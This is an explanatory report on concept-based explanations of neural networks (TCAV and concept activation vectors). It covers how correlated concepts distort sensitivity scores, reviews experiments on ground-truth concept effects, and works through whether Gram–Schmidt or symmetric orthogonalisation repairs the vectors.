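# Can orthogonalising concept vectors repair explanations that assume independent concepts?

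## What goes wrong when an explanation treats concepts as independent?

Concept-based explanation methods use familiar terms to describe what a trained neural network responds to. A network that sorts photographs works on pixel values and long lists of internal numbers, which mean little to a person. Someone asking why it labelled a picture "zebra" would rather hear about stripes. Older methods highlight the pixels that mattered most, which shows where in the picture the evidence was but not what it was. Concept-based methods find a direction inside the network that represents a concept the user names, then measure how strongly the output depends on that direction.

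*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method on which much later work builds. TCAV handles each concept separately. An analyst builds a vector and computes a score for stripes, then does the same for grassland, and neither calculation uses the other concept.

Concepts are rarely independent in real data. Photographs with zebra stripes tend to include grass, so a vector built for either concept tends to contain part of the other. The explanation then attributes the effect of grass to stripes, or the reverse. Statisticians call the same error omitted-variable bias. If a regression leaves out a relevant predictor, the coefficients of correlated predictors absorb its effect. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) applies that diagnosis to all methods that score concepts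 one at a time.

Researchers have proposed correcting the error by making the concept vectors orthogonal, by estimating each direction while holding the other concepts fixed, or by dividing the shared part according to an explicit rule. How well these methods work depends on what a concept vector and its score measure.

### Activations and concept vectors

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of *m* numbers, called its activations, which is a point in an *m*-dimensional activation space. The network can be split at that layer into two functions. The function *f* turns an input *x* into the activations *f*(*x*), and *h* turns those activations into the output for one class, such as the raw score for "zebra".

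The working assumption is that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, so adding stripes to a picture should shift its activations in roughly the same direction whatever else the picture shows. To find the direction, the analyst assembles a probe dataset of examples with and without the concept. These need not come from the network's training data. Kim and colleagues ran some experiments with only 30 images per concept from a search engine, and used random images for comparison.

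There are two common ways to turn a probe dataset into a vector. One, used by Kim and colleagues, is to train a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and classifies the concept as present if the total is positive. Its boundary is a flat surface in activation space, and the list of weights, called the classifier-weight vector, is perpendicular to that surface.

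A simpler alternative is to average the activations of the examples with the concept, average those without it, and subtract the second average from the first. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue for this difference-of-means vector in *Navigating Neural Space*. They derive it by predicting each activation from the label, whereas a classifier predicts the label from the activations. The regression coefficient is the covariance of the activation and the label divided by the variance of the label. For yes-or-no labels, this equals the difference of the two averages, up to a constant factor.

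The classifier's weight vector and the difference of means can point in quite different directions. Pahde and colleagues show why with simulated two-dimensional activations, where the concept shifts points along the horizontal axis and random variation runs at an angle to it. The classifier's weights turn away from the variation because that separates the groups better. The difference of means stays on the horizontal axis because the variation averages out. In image classifiers, they compared both vectors with the change in activations when the concept is added to or removed from an image. The difference of means was closer to that change on three datasets, at every convolutional layer of the network they examined. The classifier's weights were better at detecting whether the concept was present, as expected.

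This result does not carry over to concepts that occur together. Pahde and colleagues call everything in the activations that is unrelated to the concept a "distractor", including, according to a footnote, the signal of other concepts. In their simulation the distractors vary independently of the concept label, so they average out. The signal of a concept that tends to occur with the labelled one does not average out. Suppose sky appears in 90 percent of the airplane pictures in a probe dataset and in 30 percent of the others. If the two concepts add up in activation space, the average activations of the two groups differ by the airplane direction plus 0.6 times the sky direction. *ConceptBasis* (2026) illustrates this kind of confounding with an airplane vector that also captures sky. Pahde and colleagues leave disentangling correlated concept directions to future research.

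### Sensitivity and the TCAV score

Once there is a vector, the method asks what happens to the class output if the activations move a small step along it. Kim and colleagues define the sensitivity of a class to a concept, for one input, as

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here v is the concept vector, scaled to length one, and ∇h is the gradient, which lists how fast the output rises with each activation. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The TCAV score is the share of a class's examples for which the sensitivity is positive.

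A layer with two activations is enough to show the calculation. Let the concept vector be (0.6, 0.8), and let the class have four images:

| Image | Gradient of the class output | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00 |
| B | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14 |
| C | (−1.0, 0.5) | −0.60 + 0.40 = −0.20 |
| D | (2.0, −1.0) | 1.20 − 0.80 = 0.40 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Image B counts as much as image A, although its sensitivity is about a seventh as large. Kim and colleagues point out that the score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, and that another measure could take its size into account.

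A score near 0.5 normally means that the concept has no consistent influence. But any set of images yields a vector, even if the images have nothing in common, so Kim and colleagues add a significance test. They build the vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random images, and accept the concept only if the scores differ reliably from 0.5. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) use 30 vectors per concept and compare their scores with those of vectors built from two sets of random images. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* reports that two runs with different random images can lead to different conclusions about the same model, and that adding more random images makes the vector more stable, but not always the score.

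The test checks only whether scores are consistent from run to run, so it does not detect overlap between concepts. A vector for "red" that reliably contains some "triangle" will still give consistent scores.

### When vectors overlap

The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, −1 if they point in opposite directions, and 0 if they are orthogonal, meaning at right angles. Moving along one of two orthogonal vectors produces no movement along the other.

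Overlap between concept vectors can make a concept seem to matter to a class when it doesn't. Suppose a network encodes "triangle" along (1, 0) and "red" along (0, 1). The estimated triangle vector is correct, but the estimated red vector is (0.6, 0.8), because many red things in the probe dataset were triangles. The two estimated vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If a class's output depends only on triangles, with a gradient of (1, 0) for every image, its sensitivity is 1 along the triangle vector and 0.6 along the red one. Both sensitivities are positive for every image, so both concepts get a TCAV score of 1.

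A similarity of 0.05 would have had the same effect, since only the sign counts. In most layers, though, the gradient changes from image to image, so a slight overlap may not raise the score to 1. Where nothing nonlinear follows the layer, the gradient is the same for every input, so the score of a single vector can only be 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues exclude such layers from their tests for that reason.

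Concept vectors often overlap. Kim and colleagues noted in 2017 that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often give vectors that are "far from orthogonal". They saw this as natural and even useful, and proposed a relative vector, trained to separate one concept from the other instead of from random images. In language models, the similarities can be very high. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compares vectors for 1,036 concepts. In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth versus coldness has a cosine similarity of 0.943 with the vector for empathy versus indifference, while its median similarity with the other concepts is 0.163.

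Two concept vectors can be accurate and still highly similar. Warmth and empathy are close in meaning, and a network may well encode them along nearly the same direction. The same analysis found that the distance between each concept and its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise in the directions, so even close neighbours were distinguishable. However, cosine similarity cannot show whether two vectors overlap because the network encodes the concepts similarly or because the examples mixed them up.

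### The hidden assumption

Analysts name a concept vector after the label on its probe dataset. Nicolson and colleagues observe that this assumes the label completely and accurately describes what the vector encodes. Calling a vector "red", for example, assumes that it encodes only red.

Kim and colleagues had in effect published a counterexample. They built a "CEO" vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties in the executives' photographs. Kim and colleagues rightly presented this as a way to uncover biases in a set of example images, but it also means that a high "CEO" score for some class could come from clothing.

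Nicolson and colleagues call the condition entanglement and define it through dot products. A vector v for concept 1 should at least have a larger dot product with the activations of images that contain concept 1 than with those of images that do not. It is entangled with concept 2 if the same holds for concept 2:

a⁺ · v > a⁻ · v, for every a⁺ from an image with concept 2 and every a⁻ from an image without it

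In that case, they argue, the analyst cannot separate the model's sensitivity to concept 1 from its sensitivity to concept 2, and will not notice that the score for one includes the effect of the other.

Taken literally, the definition is very strict, because a single image on the wrong side is enough to declare a vector free of entanglement. Nicolson and colleagues report that the classifiers behind concept vectors typically reach 80 to 95 percent accuracy even on the concept they were built for. In practice, they judge entanglement by degree, using cosine similarities and the distributions of the dot products. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) proposes graded measures for a subspace, which may be a single direction or several. Purity is the error rate of a classifier predicting the other concept from the subspace. Interference is how much erasing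 the subspace from the activations damages the other concept. A subspace with high purity and low interference is considered disentangled. The rest of this report uses "entanglement" more loosely, for a vector that also responds to another concept to some degree.

### Red triangles

Testing how entanglement affects TCAV scores requires a network whose use of each concept is known. Nicolson and colleagues built an artificial image dataset called Elements for this purpose. Each image shows four objects, each with a colour, a shape and a texture. The simple version has three colours (red, green, blue), four shapes (square, circle, triangle, plus) and three textures (spots, stripes, solid). Classes include combinations of concepts, such as "striped triangles", and an image can belong to several classes at once. They trained a six-layer convolutional network until its accuracy on the training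 images exceeded 99.99 percent.

They made three versions of the collection, which differ only in how red and triangle go together, and trained a network on each:

| Version | Rule | Similarity of the red and triangle vectors |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely | No positive association |
| E2 | Only triangles can be red; triangles may also be green or blue | Small and positive |
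| E3 | All red objects are triangles and all triangles are red | Close to the similarity of a concept with itself |

The last entry depends on how the researchers measured similarity. They trained many vectors for each concept, using different random images, and report the average similarity between vectors from different runs. Vectors from two runs for the same concept are not identical, so a concept's similarity with itself also has to be measured. In E3, the red and triangle vectors were almost as similar as two vectors trained for the same concept. The dot products followed the same pattern. In E1, triangle images scored about the same along the red vector as random images did, but in E2 and E3 they scored higher.

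Nicolson and colleagues then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles" in E1 and E2. Membership in this class depends only on stripes and shape, so every other concept should get a low or insignificant score. In E1, only stripes and triangle had high scores across several layers, as expected. In E2, red also had a high score. An analyst who didn't know the dataset's rules would have reported that the network uses red to identify the class.

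The paper concludes that the network is unlikely to use red to recognise striped triangles. A network that relied on red would miss the green and blue striped triangles that E2 allows, but this one correctly classified all 2,374 test images, out of 5,000, that contained striped triangles. The paper attributes the high score to the association between the two vectors.

This is good evidence that the network doesn't require red or use it in place of shape, assuming that a fair number of the 2,374 images had striped triangles only in green or blue, which seems safe. It is only weak evidence that red doesn't raise the output at all. Suppose the output rises by 10 when a striped triangle is present and by 1 more when something red is present, and the network answers "yes" above 5. This network would make no mistakes, but a positive sensitivity to red would be the correct finding. Accuracy can't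 rule out such a dependence because it reflects only which side of the threshold the output falls on, whereas TCAV measures the output's slope. Training on E2 could plausibly produce this dependence, since every red object there is a triangle. The comparison with E1 doesn't rule it out either, because the two versions have separately trained networks as well as different vectors. Recolouring a striped triangle and comparing the outputs would be a more direct test. The paper's interpretation still seems more likely, but the experiment does not establish it.

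It is also unclear how much of the overlap comes from the network rather than from the probe images. In Elements, a probe image for "red" contains four red objects, with shapes and textures drawn from the combinations that occur in the dataset. Under the rule of E2, all four must be triangles. The vector for "red" therefore separates red triangles from random objects, and it would partly point towards "triangle" even if the network encoded colour and shape in orthogonal directions. Nicolson and colleagues noticed something similar in a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The vector for "sidewalk" was unusually close to the one for "hedge", and many of the example pictures of hedges also showed a path or road.

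Repairing the vectors requires data that can distinguish colour from shape. E2 provides this because it contains green and blue triangles. In E3, no object has one property without the other, so no calculation on its images can separate the two, and nothing in the data required the network to learn the difference.

Rane and colleagues offer cleaner evidence that entangled scores can be wrong, because their network could not have learned the concept being tested. They trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions, none of which had a circular frame like the view through a microscope, and then examined it with other photographs, adding the frame to some. In these test images, the frame's correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. The importance assigned to the frame should have been near zero throughout, but with both kinds of concept vector it stayed high and varied as the correlation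 changed. In a companion experiment, they added a timestamp, also absent from training, to images that had the frame, and examined a network that did rely on the frame. The difference-of-means vector gave the timestamp about 9 percent of the total importance, while the classifier-weight vector gave it anything from 0.5 to 11 percent, depending on the set of images. An unfamiliar object can disturb a network's output a little, so the true figure may not be exactly zero, but that would hardly explain swings of this size.

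### Why "red" also means "not blue"

Concepts that exclude each other cause negative overlap between their vectors. In Elements, an object has only one colour, and Nicolson and colleagues found that the vectors for different colours often had negative cosine similarities. They write that the red vector encodes "not blue" and "not green" as well as red. They suggest that the network represents this exclusion because the presence of red makes blue less likely.

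Some of this would happen without any such learning. Assume that a network encodes red, green and blue along three directions r, g and b, of equal length and at right angles. Images for the concept "red" contain only red objects, and the random images contain all three colours in equal parts. Subtracting the averages gives

r − (r + g + b)/3 = ⅔r − ⅓g − ⅓b

This vector includes green and blue with negative signs. Its cosine similarity with the corresponding vector for blue is −½, even though the network's own colour directions are orthogonal. With *k* colours the similarity is −1/(*k* − 1), or −0.2 for six colours. This is consistent with another observation by Nicolson and colleagues, that the negative similarities were weaker in the standard version of Elements, which has six colours, and varied with the number of concepts in each group. They used classifier weights, for which this arithmetic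 is only a rough guide, so it does not rule out their explanation, but negative similarity alone does not prove that explanation.

Suppose the output for a class falls whenever blue is present and is unaffected by the other colours. Its sensitivity along the red vector above is then positive, so TCAV will score red as counting in the class's favour. The formal definition of entanglement does not cover this case, because its inequality runs in only one direction. Nicolson and colleagues doubt that such groups will occur in natural photographs, where concepts rarely divide into a few exclusive options. But the comparison images matter there too. In a melanoma classifier, changing only the negative examples altered which concepts appeared to be related.

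## What would count as a model's true sensitivity to a concept?

Repairing a concept vector requires knowing what value the repaired vector should give. Researchers have used several quantities as a model's sensitivity to a concept, and these can have different values for the same network. A simple linear model shows how they differ and how large an error correlated concepts cause.

### A linear model of the error

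Suppose that an image either has or lacks each of several concepts. Let t_k be 1 if concept k is present and 0 if it is absent. The model assumes that concepts add up in activation space:

a = p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + … + noise

Here a is the list of activations. The vector p_k is the encoding direction of concept k, the change in activations when that concept appears and nothing else changes. The noise covers everything the labels do not describe, and it varies independently of them. The class output is a weighted sum of the activations, w · a, so its gradient is w for every image. Adding concept k to an image then changes the output by

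s_k = w · p_k

This is the model's true sensitivity to concept k. In real networks, the layers after the chosen one are usually nonlinear, so the gradient changes from image to image, and a concept may shift the activations differently in different images. But a method that gets the wrong answer in the linear model is unlikely to do better in a real network.

The analyst does not know p₁ and has to estimate it from a probe dataset. Suppose there are two concepts, each present in half of the examples, with a label correlation of ρ. Concept 2 then appears in a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the examples that have concept 1, and in a share (1 − ρ)/2 of those that lack it. The two shares differ by ρ, and the noise averages out, so with enough examples the difference-of-means vector for concept 1 is

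v₁ = p₁ + ρp₂

The sensitivity along this vector is

w · v₁ = s₁ + ρs₂

The term ρs₂ is the part of concept 2's effect that the explanation attributes to concept 1. Unless each concept is present in half of the examples, the difference between the two shares replaces ρ, like the 0.6 for sky in the airplane example. Each additional correlated concept adds its own term. Scaling the vector to length one, as TCAV does, changes the size of the result but not its sign.

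This term can attribute one concept's effect to another, as with red and triangle, and it can also reverse the sign of the measured sensitivity. If ρ = 0.6, s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −2, the measured value is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so a concept that raises the output appears to lower it. Collecting more examples in the same way does not help, because the estimate converges to s₁ + ρs₂.

The angle between p₁ and p₂ does not appear in the formula. The difference of means recovers p₁ when the labels are uncorrelated, however much the two encoding directions overlap. Correlated labels introduce an error even when the encoding directions are orthogonal.

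### Effects, gradients and variance

One way to define sensitivity is to change the image and see what the network does. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, give the example of a bicycle detector trained on photographs in which cars and bicycles often appear together. If editing the cars out of the pictures leaves the output for "bicycle" virtually unchanged, cars have no effect on it, whatever the correlation. They define the causal concept effect of a concept C on a network f as

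CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where I is an image and E is an average over images. The "do" comes from the theory of causal inference. It means that someone sets the concept to present or absent, instead of picking out images that already have it or lack it. In the linear model, the causal concept effect of concept k is s_k.

Leaving out the "do" gives the difference between the network's average output on images that happen to have the concept and its average output on the rest. Goyal and colleagues use this difference as a baseline. In the linear model it equals w times the difference of the average activations, which is again s₁ + ρs₂. So the sensitivity along an unscaled difference-of-means vector is the same number an analyst would get by comparing average outputs on the probe images, without looking inside the network.

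TCAV measures a gradient instead. In the linear model, the gradient along p_k equals the causal concept effect, but in a real network the two can differ even if the vector is perfect. Suppose that adding a concept raises the raw score for a class from 10 to 12, and that the network converts raw scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function. The sensitivity of the raw score is clearly positive, yet the probability rises by only about 0.00004. Conversely, many networks contain units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. Below the threshold the gradient is zero, although adding the whole concept might switch the unit on.

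Other methods, such as the ICON decomposition of Rane and colleagues, measure what share of a layer's variance a concept accounts for. In the linear model, this share depends on the length of p_k and on how often the concept occurs, but not on w. A concept can therefore account for most of a layer's variance without affecting the output.

A small example has all these quantities at once. Let the encoding directions be p₁ = (3, 0) and p₂ = (0, 1), let the output weights be w = (0, 2), and let ρ be 0.6, with no noise:

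| Quantity | Concept 1 | Concept 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal concept effect | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient along the unscaled difference-of-means vector | 1.2 | 2 |
| Share of the layer's variance | 90% | 10% |

Concept 1 accounts for nine tenths of the variance but has no effect on the output. Its measured sensitivity of 1.2 comes entirely from concept 2. The causal concept effect is the natural target for determining which concepts change what the network does, and the gradient along the encoding direction is a local approximation to it. Variance shares are useful for measuring how prominently a layer represents a concept.

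### Direct and total effects

Some concepts occur together because one causes the other, as when smiling bares the teeth. Suppose that teeth are visible in 80 percent of smiling faces and 20 percent of other faces, and that a network's output for "happy" rises by 1 for a smile and by 2 for visible teeth. Adding a smile while keeping the mouth closed raises the output by 1, which is the direct effect of smiling. If adding a smile also raises the chance of visible teeth from 20 to 80 percent, the output rises on average by 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2, which is the total effect.

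If half of the faces smile, the label correlation is 0.6, and the difference-of-means vector for smiling gives a sensitivity of exactly 2.2. So the formula s₁ + ρs₂ correctly gives the total effect of concept 1 when concept 1 causes concept 2 and nothing else links them. The vector for visible teeth gives 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, which is wrong on either reading, because baring the teeth does not itself cause a smile in this example. The probe dataset contains the same correlation in both cases, so the analyst can tell which number has a causal meaning only by knowing how the concepts arise.

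Goyal and colleagues choose the direct effect. Their formal model sets one concept and leaves the others unchanged. This seems the better choice for explaining a network, because it is a fact about faces that smiles tend to bare teeth, and the network's output would depend on teeth in the same way even if smiles didn't bare them. Someone who wants to predict how the outputs would change if a population smiled more would need the total effect.

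The direct effect is not always well defined. Goyal and colleagues note that changing one concept alone may be impossible if some concepts exclude each other. For example, a bar that stops being red must take some other colour. In such cases they compare two specific values, such as red and green, which also removes the ambiguity of a "red" vector that partly represents "not blue".

### Ground truth from paired images

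The cleanest way to measure a concept's true effect on a model is to make two versions of the same image that differ only in that concept, then compare the model's outputs. The average difference over many such pairs is the causal concept effect. Making these pairs requires control over how the images are generated, so most tests use artificial data.

Goyal and colleagues generated images of a single bar, horizontal or vertical, red or green, and trained a small network to report the orientation. They could recolour any bar and leave its position and width alone. In one dataset, 90 percent of the horizontal bars and 10 percent of the vertical ones were red. The network still learned to ignore colour, so the true effect was zero, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0. They also report results for four other datasets:

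| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | Difference in average outputs | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

The linear formula comes close to most of these figures. In the 60/40 dataset, colour and orientation have a label correlation of 0.2. If the network classifies almost perfectly without using colour, orientation changes its output by about 1, so the difference in average outputs should be 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. The reported value is 0.21. For the 99/1 dataset, assuming that the effects of colour and orientation add up to 1, the formula gives 0.58 + 0.98 × 0.42 = 0.99, against a reported 1.00. It is less accurate for the 99/50 dataset, where it gives 0.78 against a reported 0.69, presumably because the two effects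 are not additive there.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV overstates the importance of colour. The datasets where colour has no effect support this. The others support it less clearly, because a TCAV score of 0.96 is consistent with a true effect of 0.39. The score measures how often the sensitivity is positive, and the true effect was positive. Even an effect of 0.00 leaves some doubt, since Goyal and colleagues measured it on predicted probabilities, which may not show a small influence on the model's raw score.

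Ordinary photographs don't come with the second version of the image, so Goyal and colleagues tried to produce it with a generative model, a network trained to draw images with a given class and concept. On the bar datasets, the effects estimated from generated pairs were 0.02, 0.59, 0.49 and 0.44, in the order of the table, close to the true values. They also tested photographs of bathrooms and showers, some with a cut-out object pasted in. With the object in 99 percent of the bathrooms and 1 percent of the showers, the estimate was 0.651 and the true effect 0.694. They warn that the generative model can itself learn the correlation, for example by drawing cars when asked for bicycles, and that nobody can fully rule this out without ground truth.

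Paired images also reveal the encoding direction, which let Pahde and colleagues check their concept vectors. In the linear model, subtracting one version's activations from the other's cancels everything the two share and leaves p_k. The striped-triangle test of Nicolson and colleagues had no such pairs.

### The difference of means against the truth

Classifier weights lie further from the encoding direction than the difference of means does, and Pahde and colleagues worked out where they end up when the noise runs at an angle. Let the concept shift the activations along (1, 0). Add noise with variance σ² in every direction, and further noise with variance 1 along the line (sin τ, cos τ), where τ is an angle. The weights that keep the classifier's totals least spread out within each group are proportional to

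(1, −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ))

For τ = 45° and σ² = 0.5, the weights are (1, −0.5). If the class output rises only along the vertical axis, with a gradient of (0, 1), its true sensitivity to the concept is 0, but its sensitivity along these weights is −0.5.

Pahde and colleagues ran a similar test with a classifier whose weights were (1, −1) and a concept that shifted the activations along (1, 1). The dot product is zero, so the classifier was insensitive to the concept. As they rotated the noise through half a turn, the sensitivity along the difference of means stayed at zero, but the sensitivity along the weights of a support vector machine, the type of linear classifier most often used for concept vectors, changed with the angle of the noise. In 1,024 dimensions with 100 further sources of random variation, the difference of means again stayed close to the true direction, while the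 support vector machine's weights did not.

To test trained networks, they used FunnyBirds, a program that draws cartoon birds from five parts: beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. They defined ten classes, each by a single part, such as a yellow beak or a red wing of a certain shape. All other parts were random, so a network could identify the class only from its defining part. They trained on up to 500 images per class and computed TCAV scores for the defining parts at the last convolutional layer. They reported each score's distance from the neutral value of 0.5, which can be at most 0.5.

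Averaged over the ten classes, the difference of means reached the full 0.5 in two image networks, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, but the classifier weights fell short in both. In a third network, ResNet18, every kind of vector reached 0.5. Pahde and colleagues explain that ResNet18's sensitivity to a part was spread over the whole picture, so noise in irrelevant regions could not outweigh it.

These scores are weaker evidence than they look. The network had to use every concept in the test, so a method that found strong sensitivity to everything would have scored perfectly. The distance from 0.5 also ignores direction, so a score of 0, which means the part always counts against its own class, is treated the same as a score of 1. The test can detect when a vector misses a real effect but not when it shows a false one, and false effects are the main worry with correlated concepts.

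Another of their experiments is harder to pass with a wrong vector. They trained networks to rely on a shortcut, then continued training with a penalty on the squared sensitivity along the estimated concept vector. If the vector is accurate, the network should stop relying on the shortcut. In one case the shortcut was extra brightness in 20 percent of the hand X-rays from one age group. In the other it was a timestamp on 1 percent of the melanoma pictures. The table gives the accuracy of VGG16 when every test image carried the shortcut:

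| Vector used for the correction | Brightness | Timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Classifier weights, four kinds | 0.55–0.70 | 0.30–0.37 |
| Difference of means | 0.75 | 0.69 |

For brightness, Pahde and colleagues also computed TCAV scores along the true directions after the correction. The scores' distance from 0.5 fell from 0.29 to 0.14 when the correction used the difference of means, but only to 0.24 or 0.25 when it used classifier weights. In a vision transformer, a different type of image network, however, logistic-regression weights did slightly better than the difference of means on brightness by both measures.

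Together these experiments make a good case for the difference of means, but only for distractors that are independent of the concept. Pahde and colleagues' proof shows how large the error is otherwise. It adds noise to the activations, multiplies the noise by the concept label minus its average, and uses independence to conclude that the product averages to zero. If the added term is instead the signal of a second concept, p₂t₂, the product averages to p₂ times the covariance of the two labels. Dividing by the variance of the first label, as the estimate does, leaves ρp₂, the same error as in the linear formula. FunnyBirds could not have revealed this error because its other parts were chosen at random, so none was correlated with the defining part.

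### What the TCAV score loses by counting signs

A TCAV score is a poor measure of how well a repair works, because it depends only on the sign of each sensitivity. If a repair reduces a false sensitivity from 0.6 to 0.01 on every image, the score stays at 1. TCAV also groups sensitivities of exactly zero with negative ones, so a concept with no effect on any image gets a score of 0, the same as a concept that always counts against the class.

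In practice the estimated sensitivity is never exactly zero, because the vector depends on which examples the analyst drew. With N random examples, the variance of the vector and of each sensitivity falls in proportion to 1/N. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* attributes the score's remaining instability to images whose sensitivity is close to zero, where a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign.

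*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) models a single image's estimated sensitivity S as normally distributed with variance σ²/N around μ, the value the estimate would reach with unlimited data. The image counts as positive with probability Φ(√N μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As N grows, this probability approaches 1 if μ is positive and 0 if μ is negative, so the count becomes reliable. If μ is zero, the probability is one half for every N, and the count has a variance of 1/4, the largest possible for a number between 0 and 1.

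The usual remedy is to split the examples into batches, compute a score from each batch, and average the scores. This lowers the variance, but each vector is computed from fewer examples, so the average moves towards 0.5 even for concepts that matter. Schnoor and colleagues replace the count with a smooth score, Φ(αS), which is near 0.5 when the sensitivity S is near zero and close to 0 or 1 when S is large in magnitude. α sets how steep the transition is, and a very large α recovers the ordinary count. They recommend either choosing α to match the average score of the batch method or setting α = √N/σ, which makes the score equal to the probability that μ is positive, given the observed sensitivity and no prior preference for any value of μ.

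Their formulas give these variances for an image with μ = 0:

| Score | Variance |
|---|---|
| Ordinary count, one vector | 0.25 |
| Average of five batches | 0.05 |
| Smooth score matched to five batches | 0.032 |
| Smooth score set to a probability | 0.083 |

None of these values depends on N. Both recommended settings make the transition steeper as the data grow, so they reduce the instability for an exactly neutral image but don't remove it. A fixed α would eventually remove it, but would also change the score's interpretation. But exactly neutral images are probably rare. In experiments with ten attributes and ten bird species, Schnoor and colleagues found that the variance of the class scores fell for every method as the number of examples increased.

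The bird experiments also separate this instability from the error caused by correlated concepts. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a vector for an attribute can pick up other features of those species. As a second reference, Schnoor and colleagues compared birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaged the results. As the number of examples grew, some of the smooth scores moved slightly further from this reference, because the random error shrank and the systematic difference between the two directions became easier to see. They conclude that smoothing cannot remove confounding from the concept direction. In the linear model, μ is s₁ + ρs₂, up to scaling. If concept 1 has no effect, concept 2 has a positive one and the labels are positively correlated, the score meant to be a probability approaches 1 as the probe dataset grows.

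## When does orthogonalisation give the right answer, and when a wrong one?

Correlated labels make the estimated concept vectors overlap, and an obvious repair is to orthogonalise the vectors, which removes the overlap. This takes little compute and requires only the vectors, not the probe dataset or its labels. But there are many ways to make vectors orthogonal, and they give different sensitivities.

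A small case of the linear model is enough to compare them. A layer has two neurons. The network encodes concept 1 along p₁ = (1, 0) and concept 2 along p₂ = (0, 1), and its output depends only on concept 2, so the output weights are w = (0, 1). The true sensitivity is 0 for concept 1 and 1 for concept 2. Each concept is present in half of the probe examples, and the label correlation is 0.5. With enough examples, the difference-of-means vectors are

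v₁ = p₁ + 0.5p₂ = (1, 0.5)

v₂ = p₂ + 0.5p₁ = (0.5, 1)

Their cosine similarity is 0.8. The measured sensitivity to concept 1 is w · v₁ = 0.5, all of it borrowed from concept 2.

### One vector at a time

Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation takes the vectors in order. It leaves the first unchanged, subtracts from the second the part that lies along the first, subtracts from the third the part that lies in the span of the first two, and so on. The part of a vector a that lies along a vector b is b multiplied by (a · b)/(b · b).

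Suppose the analyst keeps v₂ and corrects v₁. The dot product v₁ · v₂ is 1 and v₂ · v₂ is 1.25, so the part to remove is 0.8v₂ = (0.4, 0.8). Subtracting it from v₁ leaves (0.6, −0.3), which is orthogonal to v₂. The sensitivity along this new vector is −0.3, so concept 1 still appears to affect the output, but now by lowering it. If the gradient is the same for every image, the TCAV score for concept 1 falls from 1 to 0, and both scores are misleading.

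The change of sign does not depend on the value of ρ. Whenever the encoding directions are orthogonal and equally long, Gram–Schmidt turns p₁ + ρp₂ into a multiple of p₁ − ρp₂. After scaling to length one, the false sensitivity is still 0.45 in size, but with the opposite sign. The correction overshoots because v₁ contains some of p₂ and v₂ contains some of p₁. Both contribute to the overlap between the two vectors, and Gram–Schmidt removes all of it from v₁.

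The order also matters:

| Procedure | Vector for concept 1 | Sensitivity | Vector for concept 2 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| No correction | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | 1 |
| Gram–Schmidt, v₁ kept | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | (−0.3, 0.6) | 0.6 |
| Gram–Schmidt, v₂ kept | (0.6, −0.3) | −0.3 | (0.5, 1) | 1 |

Neither order gives the right direction for either concept. Gram–Schmidt works if the vector it keeps is already accurate. For example, if an analyst estimates concept 2 from paired images, or from a separate probe dataset in which it occurs independently of concept 1, then v₂ is (0, 1). Subtracting the part of v₁ along v₂ leaves (1, 0), the correct direction for concept 1. This still relies on the network encoding the two concepts at right angles.

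### All vectors at once

Symmetric orthogonalisation, also called Löwdin orthogonalisation, treats all the vectors alike. With two vectors of equal length, it turns both outwards by the same angle until they are perpendicular, as *Symmetric orthogonalization and probabilistic weights in resource quantification* (2025) illustrates. In the example, v₁ and v₂ are 36.9 degrees apart, so each turns by 26.6 degrees. v₁ becomes (1, 0) and v₂ becomes (0, 1), and both sensitivities are correct.

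For any number of vectors, let V be the matrix with the vectors as its columns, and let G = VᵀV be the table of their dot products. The new vectors are the columns of

V G^(−1/2)

where G^(−1/2) is the symmetric, positive definite matrix that gives the inverse of G when multiplied by itself. *LOCU* (2026) points out that this formula favours no particular ordering of the columns. The vectors must be linearly independent, or G has no inverse. In the example,

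G = [1.25, 1; 1, 1.25] and G^(−1/2) = [4/3, −2/3; −2/3, 4/3]

with a semicolon separating the rows. The new vector for concept 1 is therefore (4/3)v₁ − (2/3)v₂ = (1, 0).

The usual argument for this method is that it changes the vectors as little as possible. *Geometry of the canonical Van Vleck transformation* (2014) proves that, of all sets of orthogonal unit vectors, the symmetric method's set has the smallest total squared distance from the originals. In the example, that total is 0.50, compared with 0.92 for Gram–Schmidt when v₂ is kept and both resulting vectors are scaled to length one.

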